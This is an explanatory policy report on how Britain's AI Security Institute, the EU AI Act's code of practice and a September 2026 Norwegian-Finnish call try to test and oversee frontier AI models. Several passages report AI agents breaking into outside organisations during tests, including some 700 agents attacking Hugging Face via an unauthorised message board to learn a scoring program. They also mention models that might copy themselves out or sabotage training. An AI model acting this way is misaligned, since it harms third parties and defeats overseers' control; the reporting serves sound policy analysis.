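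The British government responded publicly that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". The institute can also point to its findings on Mythos Preview, which it published in April, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Security experts cited them widely. The institute's budget is nearly nine times that of its American counterpart, so it may well find dangers that American testers miss, including dangers to American systems.

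Britain also has more selfish reasons. In his October speech, Narayan said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. Ministers want to find such weaknesses before attackers do, and they learn from the institute's early tests roughly how good attackers' tools will soon be. The institute also gives Britain a role in AI policy separate from the European Union's, which relies more on regulation. Burnham wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" on common standards and planned to pursue this through the G20. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so the two governments' disagreement went beyond who should test first.

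### Which models came back

Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so access to Gemini was weak evidence that the White House had released those two companies from its request.

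Better evidence came with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The institute and OpenAI have both confirmed that the institute tested the model before release, four weeks after the reported reversal. The institute therefore has access to OpenAI's models, whether or not that access was ever interrupted.

| Model | When | Did the institute get early access? | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Yes | The institute published findings |
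| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Launched 1 September | No | De Zoete |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Yes | De Zoete and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Launched 22 September | Unclear | – |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Launched 22 September | Unclear | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | Yes | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Yes | The institute and OpenAI |
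| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Autumn | Unclear | – |

ITPro linked the White House request to the three models that the companies launched on 22 September, but couldn't get either company to confirm withholding them. The institute may have tested some of the models in the unclear cases, since testers don't announce every evaluation and a company may not want them to.

Google and OpenAI are confirmed to have resumed pre-release testing, but there is no such confirmation for Anthropic, whose model started the dispute. The institute would want early access to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is about level with GPT-6.2 Astra on a general index of capability, according to Zvi. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Burnham spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 28 November. The prime minister asked about Anthropic's own research and the pace of progress,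 and offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. The report of the call doesn't mention whether Anthropic had resumed pre-release testing.

### Voluntary testing when the home government objects

The institute's access depends on the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government. A company that values the institute's work and wants its advice can still stop cooperating if an official in Washington asks it to.

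Anthropic appears to have complied with a request from the US government, which, as far as the reports show, didn't need a new law or a formal order. The June order may help explain this, because Anthropic had recently seen what the same government could do to its business. Britain could not make a comparable threat, and de Zoete could only tell Parliament that he didn't have the model.

A British law requiring early testing would help against a reluctant company but much less against a determined American government. If Britain made such testing a condition of sale and Washington prohibited it, an American developer would probably give up the British market rather than break either country's law. The British law would still give companies a reason to resist an informal request from Washington, because complying would lose them British customers.

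Britain ended up working through the developers' home government. According to the Telegraph, Narayan lobbied for the reversal, and the report of his success came 17 days after Politico's story. This is a real but modest counterexample to the view, which Anton Leicht shares, that smaller states won't get far with Washington. It is modest because Britain is one of America's closest allies, has an institute that American companies find useful, and was asking to keep something it already had. Kenya or Singapore would have had a harder time. Washington could also make the same request again, as Narayan all but admitted.

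Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. They could learn a lot from it about methods, but their early knowledge of American models would depend on the permission Washington gives Britain. The institute can test downloadable models, including Chinese ones, without needing permission, but only once they are public. It can also test an American product as an ordinary customer, but with the safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. Narayan wants Britain to develop more of its own technology so that it has a greater say. A British frontier developer would answer to the British government, but Britain has no such developer, and building one would cost far more than £66 million a year.

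## The European Union's code of practice: a joint standard backed by law

The European Union's 27 member states, most of them small or mid-sized, share a market of about 450 million people and jointly set the terms for entering it. OpenAI would lose little by leaving Estonia, but far more by leaving the whole Union. The AI Act of 2024 sets the terms for AI. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, and companies can comply by following a 2025 code of practice.

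### How the Act reaches a developer abroad

The Act applies to companies that offer a model in the Union, wherever they have their headquarters. For a frontier developer in California, it works roughly like this:

1. The company places a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this includes building the model into a product of its own, such as a chatbot, and offering that.
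2. The company adds up the operations it used to train the model. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and so carries systemic risk. As the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out, the Commission can also classify a model this way itself, for instance after an alert from its panel of scientists.
3. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the passage with this deadline.
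4. The company takes on the duties in Article 55. It has to test the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.
5. The company shows the Commission how it meets these duties, either by following the code or by other adequate means.

A common rule of thumb for step 2 is that training takes about six operations per model weight for each token of text. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, it would need about 9.6 × 10^24, just under it, although the two models might be about equally capable.

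The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

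The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers can't avoid the duties by releasing a model for anyone to download. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Risk assessment under the code

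The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after thirteen independent experts had drafted it. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, as under the Seoul commitments, but has less freedom over its contents. The framework must cover at least four risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons; large cyberattacks; humans losing control of a model; and the manipulation of large groups of people. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one its model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the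 company can't proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

Larch, the hypothetical company whose filtered model helped volunteers to complete four of ten stages in planning a pathogen, would have to be more exact than it was under the Seoul commitments. Suppose it sets the limit at five stages and subtracts one as a safety margin. A result of four is then too high, and Larch has to improve the filter and test again. Larch still chooses both numbers, but it has to justify them to the AI Office in a "Model Report". The report also has to include its test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

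The AI Office doesn't approve the model, however. It receives the company's report by the day the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can provide an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials might therefore find a serious mistake in the report only after Europeans had started using the model. The Commission later signed the Call, which demands mandatory testing before release. European law already comes close to that, since the company has to test the model first, although nobody has to agree with its conclusions.

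### Outside testers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but leaves open who does it. The duty to use independent evaluators comes from the code of practice, so Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, slightly overstated the law in November 2026 when she described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. The code lets a company do without independent evaluators if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

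The evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power and time. The code gives 20 business days, including test design, as appropriate for most risks and methods. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, after spending months designing the test. The institute appears to meet the code's definition of an independent evaluator. If so, the code gives American developers another reason to keep working with the institute, although Britain has left the Union.

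The code also requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models for testing after release, and to promise not to retaliate against evaluators for what they publish. Companies normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These requirements go well beyond what companies promised at Seoul.

### Reporting incidents

A company's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

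| What the model led to | Days to the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

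Such a deadline could have mattered in the Australian break-in, which OpenAI identified in August but reported only in September. If a similar breach of a European health portal had counted as serious, the code would have given OpenAI five days to report it. The report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, so the portal's operators might still have had to wait to learn of the breach.

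The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. The drafters seem to have expected this, since companies must also look for incidents in the press, police reports and social media, and give outsiders a way to report them.

### Security

Signatories have to protect unreleased model weights against, at a minimum, a criminal group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They also have to guard against insiders, which in the code include AI models that might copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage their own training. The measures are mostly familiar, such as encryption, a register of every copy of the weights, background checks on staff, and sealed test environments for models.

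The code's minimum security requirements do not cover attacks by foreign intelligence services, which a company must plan for only if it expects them. In principle this is a large gap, but a frontier developer would have trouble arguing that no foreign state was interested in its work. The security duties also stop applying to any model less capable than one that people can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

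### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a higher number at the launch, and the Commission's list includes no explanation for the difference.

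Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It accepted that part of the code promotes safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, so it seems to have objected more to making safety promises to a regulator than to making them at all. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

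A company that refuses the code is still bound by the law, and has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance (Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*). Meta therefore has to do its own legal work, and can't be sure that the Commission will accept the result. Signatories get more certainty, and the Commission has to take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny as well, and reported the American administration's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

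That complaint is partly true. The code is voluntary, but a company that wants to sell a frontier model in Europe without signing it must meet the same duties in a less certain way. This is also why some companies that dislike the code signed it.

### The Commission's powers

Companies had a year to get used to the duties before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information and to access a model for its own evaluation. According to Fortune (2026), it can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

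*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a company reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Commission can also request that a company restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may talk to the company first. A company that refuses a request can be fined.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. At a turnover of €100 million, it is 15 per cent.

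The Commission can fine companies for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. It has to hear the company first and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

### Enforcement so far

In April 2026, before these powers began, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview while the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers started in August. Anthropic later offered the cybersecurity agency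 access.

The Commission used its new powers for the first time within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other, larger set went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, more than 30 of them by Mondaq's count. Most of the requests therefore concerned copyright and transparency rather than frontier safety.

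Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring one. But Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for finished AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied, so they apparently didn't test whether they could refuse.

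The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

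On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Virkkunen's explanation to journalists in Lisbon. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

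Although some news outlets had called the requests an investigation in October, Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, which an investigation could follow. Even so, the Commission has received answers that no other government outside the United States could have demanded.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The attacks happened during tests, so the exclusion would seem to cover any unreleased model involved.

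According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, but the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

This makes good sense as policy, since an attack on a hospital or website does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. It's less convincing as a reading of the text, because breaking into a server doesn't place a model on the market in any ordinary sense. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use (Springlex, *Article 55*, 2024). If that duty is to mean anything, it has to cover some of what a company does before release. The companies can reply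 that it covers development only for models they eventually sell.

A court may have to settle this dispute, which matters a great deal for the Act's usefulness because developers now run their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If the companies are right, the strongest law outside the United States and China barely covers that period.

### Traces in the companies' documents

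A company that followed the code closely would publish a somewhat different framework from one that followed only the Seoul text. For example, it would estimate when a model will pass the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which nobody promised at Seoul. If such forecasts appeared in several signatories' frameworks soon after July 2025, but not in Meta's, that would be decent evidence that the code influenced them.

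The search is difficult because the AI Office gets the complete frameworks and Model Reports, while the public gets only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce a risk. A company could make large changes for the AI Office that no outsider would see.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is mixed evidence of the code's influence. Its new Risk Reports resemble the code's Model Reports, and Anthropic had signed the code six months earlier. But California had passed its own law on frontier models in the meantime, which may also have prompted the reports. Anthropic also ended its promise to pause, the change that drew the most attention. The code has no exception for a close race, but signing it evidently did not keep Anthropic from weakening its public policy. Anthropic still has to explain to the AI Office why the risk of each new model is acceptable, and competitors'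 decisions to go ahead would be a poor justification.

### Would the rules keep products out of Europe?

Companies often object that European rules mean later and worse products for Europeans. The code could delay releases. Twenty business days of testing is four weeks, which is a long time in this industry, and a company must have its framework ready at least two weeks before release. If a company did this work only for Europe, it could launch in the United States first and in Europe later.

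The delay would be shorter than these numbers, because a company can run the tests while it finishes the model and doesn't have to wait for permission. A careful developer would do much of the work anyway and could launch everywhere at once.

European rules did not cause the clearest cases in 2026 of Europeans losing access to a frontier model, which were the American licensing order of June and the restriction of Mythos 5.1 in September. The rules may still delay some products, and a company that launches in Europe a month later doesn't have to say why. But a government worried about access to frontier models currently has more reason to worry about American policy than about European rules.

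### American pressure and a small staff

The other common objection is that the Commission won't dare to use its powers against American companies. Tech Policy Press reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The EU has also postponed other parts of the AI Act, which supports Leicht's view that enforcement is politically fragile.

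But the Commission did announce the fine against Google, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the postponement did not affect its powers over general-purpose models. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice in the first four months. These inquiries carried little risk, since a letter with questions is a small burden on a company and gives Washington little reason to retaliate. A recall or a large fine would be a better test of the Commission's resolve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter urging the Commission to act early, expected the first three to six months, a period that ends by February 2027, to set the tone for years.

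The AI Office may lack staff as well as resolve. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the Commission has since announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety, the total would be 78, while the safety chapter's drafters had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. They also wanted the Commission to match UK AISI's higher pay and faster hiring.

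The White House could also ask developers to withhold new models from the Commission, as it reportedly did with UK AISI. The code lets companies remove from their Model Reports whatever their home country's national-security laws require them to, but Article 101 mentions no such exception for a company that refuses the Commission access to a model. An American developer that withheld a model on Washington's instructions could therefore be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover, which gives it a strong reason to resist an informal request. If Washington issued a formal order, the Commission would have to decide whether to fine a company for obeying its government.

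## The Norwegian and Finnish call of September 2026 and the international body it asks for

No group of states outside the European Union has powers over frontier developers comparable to the Commission's. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the Commission's president suggested an international institution that might one day have some of those powers. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their short statement, the Call, during the United Nations General Assembly. By early December the institution did not exist, and politicians and scientists had proposed several rather different versions of it.

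### A summer of break-ins and a week of warnings

The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

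Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Straits Times reported that Meta's models had also hacked an outside organisation during testing.

These disclosures alone did not lead to a joint text in July or August. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed slower development.

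Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, disagreed, calling such percentages misleading because nobody had calculated them. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), he also objected to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar" for everyone else.

Støre told the newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The break-ins were the leaders' evidence, but the executives' warnings and the date of the General Assembly probably influenced the timing of their call more.

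They seem to have organised the Call in a hurry, partly by text message. Støre recalled that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which retells a Wall Street Journal article. Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. While there, on 20 September, he urged the United States, China and France to work with Canada on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. The Call came out the next day.

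On launch day the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the country's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He more or less conceded that it would change little, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

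### What the leaders want from companies

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They address this to the companies, so it's unclear who would make the testing mandatory. If the leaders meant a law, they should have asked governments for it. A company can drop a rule it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

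They don't define "qualified" or "sufficient" either. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, hires two security consultants and gives them its finished chatbot for three days with all the safeguards on. They find nothing serious, and Larch releases the model. Larch can claim to have met the demand, although the consultants could not have tested what a thief would get from the model after removing the safeguards.

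The EU's code of practice already covers evaluators' access and the time they need. The Commission's president signed the Call, so at least one signatory had this wording available. The others may not have wanted to endorse European rules, or they may not have had time to discuss them.

A worse problem is that the demand doesn't fit the incidents that prompted it. The models broke into other companies' systems during tests. A rule that developers must test before release would have required more such testing without making it safer. A rule on containment, meaning how developers keep a model from reaching the outside world during a test, might have helped. "Transparent safety protocols" could include containment, but the leaders don't mention it.

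### What they want from governments

The leaders call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They don't say what makes an incident serious, how soon a government must share a report, or with whom. They also promise no money in the text for the expertise. This matters most to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which are the most likely to need help paying for it.

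But the signatories could carry out much of this demand without anyone else's permission. Twenty governments could agree now on a common form for incident reports and share the reports they receive. Those with enough votes in parliament could also require developers to report incidents. This would be a modest start, but Australia would have learned of the break-in at its health statistics portal sooner if OpenAI had reported it to any of the other governments.

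### What they want from the United Nations

The call asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. "Explore" commits them to little, and readers have interpreted the proposal differently. For example, cash.ch described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out inspections itself. The leaders wrote neither "binding" nor "inspections", and "enable verification" could mean as little as keeping a list of approved testers.

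Even bringing states together would take a lot of preparation. If Larch trained a model that could run a large cyberattack on its own, roughly the following would have to happen:

1. States agree on a threshold for cyberattacks that a test can measure.
2. A tester gets enough access to Larch's model to tell whether it has crossed the threshold.
3. Larch and its home government allow the tester to pass the result on.
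4. The institution calls a meeting.
5. The states decide what to do about the model.

The Call contains a version of the fourth step, and it mentions the threshold and the testing but doesn't say how to get either. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers planned to set shared thresholds, but more than two years later there were still none. The reported American request to withhold models from UK AISI, which came to light three days after the Call, shows how a home government could stop a tester from getting any result. The leaders also don't say whether the meeting could ask Larch to stop or could only discuss the problem.

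The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that governments would have to negotiate all such details if the proposal went ahead. The leaders could sign within days because the proposal was vague, but that vagueness also makes their signatures weak evidence of what each government would accept.

### Who signed

The launch list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. Her signature did not commit the EU's member states, and only eight of the 27 signed for themselves.

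The leaders left the text open for others to join, and press counts of the countries involved soon differed. The official launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice, since 21 of the original 22 leaders are national politicians. On 23 September, Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) still gave 20 countries.

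Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Five of the Network's ten members signed, counting the Commission as the EU, but the British and American institutes, which have the best access to unreleased models, belong to governments that did not. Some signatories host AI developers, such as Cohere in Canada and G42 in the Emirates, but none of these developers is at the frontier. Reporter.gr described the countries that pushed hardest for global controls as mostly consumers of AI.

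### Washington says no

Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He had also claimed that a conspiracy was behind the growing calls for regulation. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN that rapid progress did not justify stopping AI development or constraining it with new global governance structures. He had said much the same in New Delhi in February, so the Call had not changed the American position.

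China did not sign either, but its reasons are less clear. The day before the Call came out, senior Chinese and US officials pledged further talks on AI safety. On 25 September the United States announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments with the most influence over frontier developers had begun, or at least promised, to share information about incidents in a forum that none of the Call's signatories belongs to.

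Støre complained that he heard the American president say that only beating China mattered. If that is the American government's view, an institution that treats both countries alike could in principle help, because each could slow down without falling behind the other. But both would have to trust the checks, and the American government had refused even to discuss a body that might carry them out.

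### How the Financial Stability Board works

Carney had his own plan for an institution before the Call. In the week of 14 September he told Bloomberg that the world needed a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, set up the FSB at its London summit in April 2009, after the failure of a few large banks had caused losses around the world. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories, along with EU institutions and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. It has a small staff in Basel and makes decisions by consensus. Its charter creates no legal duties, so its standards reach banks indirectly:

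1. The members agree on a standard, often one that a specialist committee has written.
2. Each member puts the standard into its own laws or rules.
3. National regulators apply the rules to their banks, and can punish a bank that breaks them.
4. Officials from other members review how well a country has done this, and the FSB publishes their report.

Every year, for instance, the FSB publishes a list of about thirty banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. The agreed standards require these banks to hold extra capital to absorb losses. National regulators, not the FSB, enforce this requirement.

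A bad review embarrasses a country's officials in front of colleagues they meet several times a year, and investors can read the report. Even without fines, this pressure has worked reasonably well in finance, though less well where a powerful member didn't want a rule.

### Could Canada copy it?

The FSB depends on national regulators who already supervise banks. Frontier AI has almost no equivalent regulators outside the EU's AI Office. If a technology stability board agreed on a good standard, most of its members would have no regulator to enforce it.

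The standards would also be harder to write than those for bank capital. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8 per cent. Bankers and regulators argue about the weights, but they agree on what the ratio is for, and auditors can check the accounts behind it. Evaluation institutes have no such common measure for AI. The Network's guidance should make their scores easier to compare, but it doesn't set a threshold for danger.

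Twelve of the Call's 20 countries, including Norway and Finland, have no seat of their own on the FSB. Canada could invite them, but it could not give the American government a motive to take part. In 2026 that government opposed having rules, whereas in 2009 it had just been through a banking crisis and wanted other countries to tighten their rules too.

Canada's ministers also described two different institutions. The FSB examines how governments regulate and leaves supervision of the banks to their regulators. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that the new board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Such a board would be more like an international version of UK AISI. It would need engineers, computers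 and access to unreleased American models, which the US government could easily cut off.

Canada was badly placed to prevent this, having pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August. Solomon was working through the G7, which includes the United States, and had convened a meeting of G20 ministers on AI safety on 18 September. But when reporters asked him on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he talked about domestic legislation and Canada's investment in safety research.

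A more modest version of the FSB that reviewed governments rather than models looks feasible. Suppose Canada, Australia, Norway and Singapore agree that developers must report a serious break-in within five days. Three of them pass laws, but Canada delays. A year later, officials from the other three publish a review that notes the delay, and the opposition reads it out in Canada's Parliament. If Canada then passes its law, OpenAI faces the same deadline in four countries. This process would not require the United States to sign the agreement or reviewers to have access to any model.

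The board would then depend on its members' willingness to legislate, whereas the FSB's members at least already regulated banks. A country that hopes to attract a data centre may prefer a forum where other members do not ask about its laws.

### The other proposals

| Proposal | Who would join | What it could verify | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's technology stability board | Canada's allies in the G7 and perhaps the wider G20 | How governments apply agreed standards; models only with developers' consent | Washington, by withholding models or, if it joins, by refusing consent |
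| A UN institution | Any UN member | Whatever its members let inspectors see | The countries that host developers, by staying out |
| Britain's G20 principles | The G20's members, including the United States and China | Nothing directly | Any member that withholds consent |
| The scientists' containment body | Undecided | Test environments and incident records | The countries that host developers, by refusing inspections |

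#### A UN institution

The UN option would include the most countries. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reproduces a post in which António Guterres, the secretary-general, welcomed the Call on the day it came out. The General Assembly can set up a new body by a vote, and no country has a veto there. But the Assembly cannot make that body's standards binding. Binding rules would normally require a treaty, which applies only to the states that ratify it.

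The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief on the same day as the Call. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with it. A panel like this can give Moldova's government the same summary of the evidence that Germany's gets. That would meet part of the Call's demand for access to expertise, but such a panel can't make a developer hand over a model.

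Støre had something stronger in mind and compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. The IAEA does most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. The five officially recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, let it inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The most important sites for frontier AI are in the United States and China, which makes the comparison less encouraging than it sounds.

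Nuclear material is also easier to track. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, while a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives. The large data centres where companies train frontier models are hard to hide, so an agency could probably count chips and measure electricity use. It would then learn how much computing a company was doing, but not what the resulting model could do.

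Setting up an agency could also take too long. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA did not begin work until 1957, even though both the United States and the Soviet Union joined. With a similar delay after September 2026, an AI agency would open in 2030, and Coxon's warning was about the end of the decade.

#### Britain's principles for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, didn't sign the Call but put forward his own plan at the same General Assembly. According to LBC, he wanted Britain to act as an honest broker in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards" for developing frontier AI, and to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027.

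The G20 has the advantage of already including the United States and China. Britain also has an institute whose findings American companies and officials take seriously, and Britain had some success with Washington in October, when the institute regained its access. Burnham did not join the Call, so he may have more room to negotiate with Trump than a leader who has just signed a demand for mandatory testing. It is unclear whether he stayed out for that reason.

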